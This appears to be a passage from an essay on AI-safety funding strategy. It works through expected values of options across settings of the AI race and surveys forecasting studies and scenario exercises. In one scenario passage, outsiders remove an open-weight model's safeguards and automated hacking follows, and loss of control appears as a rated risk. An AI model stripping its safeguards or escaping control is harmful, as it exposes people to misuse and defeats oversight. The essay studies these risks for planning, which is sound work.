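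In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tested a way to find forecasting questions with a high value of information. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters (generalists with excellent forecasting records) and produced 75 questions whose answers would substantially change those people's views of AI risk. Eight superforecasters then estimated how each answer would change the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Among questions that will be answered by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms.

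Eight forecasters are a small group. A funder also needs a slightly different measure, because news that makes extinction more likely in every setting may not change the best option. A funder should ask which answers would move its own probabilities across one of the limits above.

### Dividing the budget

If every dollar spent on a given method reduced the risk by the same amount, splitting the budget would not help. An equal split between the cheap method and public defences would give 2.225, the average of 2.35 and 2.1, which is less than the 2.35 from the cheap method alone.

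But returns usually diminish, because the first grants in a field go to its best projects. Suppose half the budget buys 70 percent of an option's effect. Splitting the budget equally between the cheap method and public defences then has an expected value of 0.7 × (2.35 + 2.1), or about 3.1. An equal split is better than spending everything on the cheap method whenever half the budget buys more than about 53 percent of each option's effect.

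The cheap method and verification do slightly better as a pair, but their benefits fall in different settings.

| Half the budget to each | Few, holding back | Few, racing | Many, racing, open models | One merged project | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap method and verification | 4.2 | 4.2 | 1.75 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Cheap method and public defences | 2.1 | 3.15 | 4.2 | 1.75 | 3.1 |

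Moving 2 percentage points of probability from "few, racing" to "many, racing" would make the two pairs equal. Nobody can forecast these probabilities that accurately, so the funder can reasonably choose between the pairs on other grounds.

One good reason to prefer a pair is that its parts are unlikely to fail together. *We need breadth first AI safety plans* criticises plans that work only if several conditions all hold, and lists eight such conditions for a safety plan that Google published in April 2025. If each condition independently had a 90 percent chance of holding, the chance that all eight hold would be only 43 percent. The cheap method and verification could both fail if developers don't cooperate, but public defences don't depend on that cooperation.

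A wider split could do better. If a quarter of the budget produced 49 percent of each option's effect (70 percent of 70 percent), dividing the money equally among all four would give 4.1 points. The four-way split beats the best pair only if a quarter of the budget produces more than about 38 percent of the effect, and some projects don't work on that little money. A verification programme that can't afford chip engineers, for example, may achieve nothing. All these calculations also add the options' benefits together, which overstates the total when two options would have prevented the same catastrophe.

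The case for dividing a budget also depends on the funder's share of the field's money. A donor who gives $10,000 to a field that receives millions barely changes the field's returns and can put everything into one option, while a foundation that supplies half of a field's money has much more reason to divide its budget.

A funder can also divide its spending over time. Suppose it spends half now on the cheap method and keeps the rest until the setting is clear. The expected value is about 4.2 if the later money is as effective as it would be today. This plan beats the best immediate pair as long as the later money keeps at least about 61 percent of its effect. In a short race it might keep much less, because people need time to turn money into research.

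Some choices also make it harder to change course. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* compares three strategies for governments: developing AI cooperatively, seeking a strategic advantage over rivals, and imposing a global moratorium. A government that starts with cooperation can switch to either of the other two, but one that starts by seeking an advantage intensifies the race and makes later cooperation much harder. When two options have similar expected values, the funder should start with the one easier to reverse.

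### Counting a change of setting

In the example so far, the funder's choice does not affect the setting. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 30 percent if a few developers race and 10 percent if they hold back. Work that makes them 5 percentage points more likely to hold back instead of racing then lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.05 × (30 − 10), or 1 percentage point. This is less than any option in the first table. A project with no other effect would have to make holding back about 12 percentage points more likely to match the cheap method.

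But verification could reduce the risk in both ways, because developers that can check on each other are more likely to hold back. If funding verification raised the chance of holding back by 5 percentage points, its expected value would rise from 2.2 to about 3.25. An increase of only 0.7 percentage points would put it ahead of the cheap method, so a funder who leaves out this effect could easily choose the wrong option.

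The calculation must also include the chance that trying to change the setting makes things worse. An attempt with a 60 percent chance of moving the setting 5 points towards restraint and a 40 percent chance of moving it 5 points towards a race is worth only 0.2 points. This risk matters most for a merger or an international project that excluded countries might see as a threat.

### Planning by scenario

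Scenario planning works without exact probabilities. It describes several plausible futures and asks which actions would help in each. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects uncontrolled superintelligence to cause human extinction, uses four:

- Off Switch and Halt, in which countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development and later use them
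- US National Project, in which the American government races to control advanced AI
- Light-Touch, in which companies continue with little government intervention
- Threat of Sabotage, in which countries keep AI development slow by threatening to disrupt each other's projects

The agenda rates each scenario as low, mid or high for loss of control, misuse, war and harmful lock-in, such as a permanent dictatorship. The national project, for example, is rated low for misuse and high for the other three. MIRI also lists about 400 research questions and shows which scenarios the most important ones are relevant to. Trends in the computing power that frontier systems need are relevant to all four scenarios, so a funder could support that research without knowing which scenario will occur.

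MIRI's ratings are too coarse to settle close choices between projects. A project that cut the risk in one scenario from 60 to 40 percent might leave that scenario's rating at "high", while a less useful project moved another scenario from "mid" to "low". The four scenarios also differ mainly in what governments do, so a race between a few companies and a race between many companies with open models could both count as Light-Touch. However, public defences reduce risk much more in the second case.

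The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, began building its scenarios with 25 facts that could affect major decisions. Its researchers kept nine, chosen to be as independent of each other as possible, and turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether one developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors. The answers can be combined in 512 ways. The researchers discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest.

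*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) describes five scenarios year by year. In one, AI progress slows until mid-2027, when the leading company finishes a giant training run. If the results are disappointing, investment collapses and AI becomes cheaper and more local. If the run succeeds, an open-weight developer matches the new model four months later, and by December outsiders have removed the open-weight model's safeguards. Automated hacking then overwhelms small companies and local governments.

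A story like this shows when public defences would have to be ready, which an expected value of 2.1 points does not. In the bad ending, governments act only after the model is loose, so a funder who waited for the first attacks would fund defences too late.

The Centre decided not to give the scenarios probabilities. It also left out futures with powerful open-weight models but no large-scale misuse, which it thought were plausible but less relevant to policy. A funder who treated the published scenarios as equally likely would therefore tend to overvalue public defences.

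An expected-value table can also make guesses look like measurements, and it leaves out the order of events and any setting that nobody thought of. Scenarios are a good way to find missing settings and check whether the table's entries make sense. But a funder with a fixed budget still needs at least rough probabilities to decide how much benefit in one scenario to give up for benefit in another.

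### Common errors

Treating the number of developers, the race and openness as independent can distort the choice. In the example, the chance of many developers is 30 percent and many developers always race, so the chance of many developers racing is also 30 percent. Multiplying the 30 percent by the 70 percent overall chance of a race would give only 21 percent. This error would lower the expected value of public defences by 0.2 to 0.3 points, about as much as the gap between them and the cheap method.

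Planning only for the most likely setting also ignores the other settings, which together can be more likely. In the example, the most likely setting is a few developers racing, where public defences are worth half as much as the cheap method, but there is a 60 percent chance of a different setting. If every funder planned only for the most likely one, nobody would fund the defences that are worth most when many developers race.

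Assuming a bad setting can help bring it about. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasts influence what they predict, since a forecast of rapid progress attracts money and talent that can speed progress up. The United States began work on an atomic bomb partly because it feared Germany would build one first. Germany gave up on a large bomb programme in 1942, but the American project continued. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) accepts that China and Russia are real threats but warns against assuming that competition with them over any technology is an arms race.

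Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual case for an American race to superintelligence is self-defeating. The case assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. If both are true, a rival has strong reason to fear the winner, so racing makes war between great powers more likely. It also makes loss of control more likely. They call this a trust dilemma, in which each side would hold back if it were confident that the other would too.

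In the example, a campaign that convinced people a race was inevitable, and so made one 2 percentage points more likely, would lose 0.4 points. A funder can prepare for a race without running such a campaign.

Ignoring what others already fund can reverse the ranking. Suppose other donors already spend as much on the cheap method as the funder's whole budget, and the table leaves this out. If half the spending produces 70 percent of the effect, doubling the spending increases the effect by only 43 percent. The funder's money would then add about 1 point instead of 2.35, and the cheap method would fall from first place to last.

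### When to calculate again

Sarma and colleagues recommend choosing in advance which events should make decision-makers reconsider their plans. One of their examples is AI systems largely automating more than half of AI research. But they advise against tying each event to a fixed response. AI has already passed several thresholds that once seemed remarkable without causing any dramatic change in policy, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. When one of the chosen events happens, the funder should therefore do a new calculation and use the result to decide what to do.

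Good triggers are easy to recognise. The Centre for Future Generations counts an agreement on AI safety only if it is binding and covers at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China. It counts an open-weight model as powerful if its training took more than 10^27 operations. The definition of an agreement will probably stay useful for longer than the fixed computing threshold.

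For a funder choosing among options like those in the example, these events should trigger a new calculation:

- Two of the three leading developers merge, or the US government takes control of one of them.
- An open-weight model matches the best closed model in a dangerous skill.
- China stops its developers from releasing frontier weights.
- A fourth developer stays within five index points of the leader for six months.
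- A leading company weakens a safeguard because of a rival, or keeps a costly one despite its rivals.
- The United States or China adopts a binding limit on the pace of AI development, or abandons one.
- Another large funder enters or leaves the same area of work.

Regular reviews are also necessary because small changes can add up without a dramatic event. Sarma and colleagues consider annual assessments too slow if AI could transform the economy in the late 2020s. The leading group's membership changed between July and November 2026, so a review every three months seems reasonable.

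A funder need not change its existing projects whenever new evidence changes which option is best. Suppose an event is 1.5 times as likely if many developers are going to race as it is otherwise. Seeing that event raises the estimated chance of that setting from 30 to 39 percent, which makes public defences the best option, but only by about 0.04 points. Cancelling grants and dismissing researchers would probably lose more than that, so the funder should keep its existing projects and put new money into public defences.
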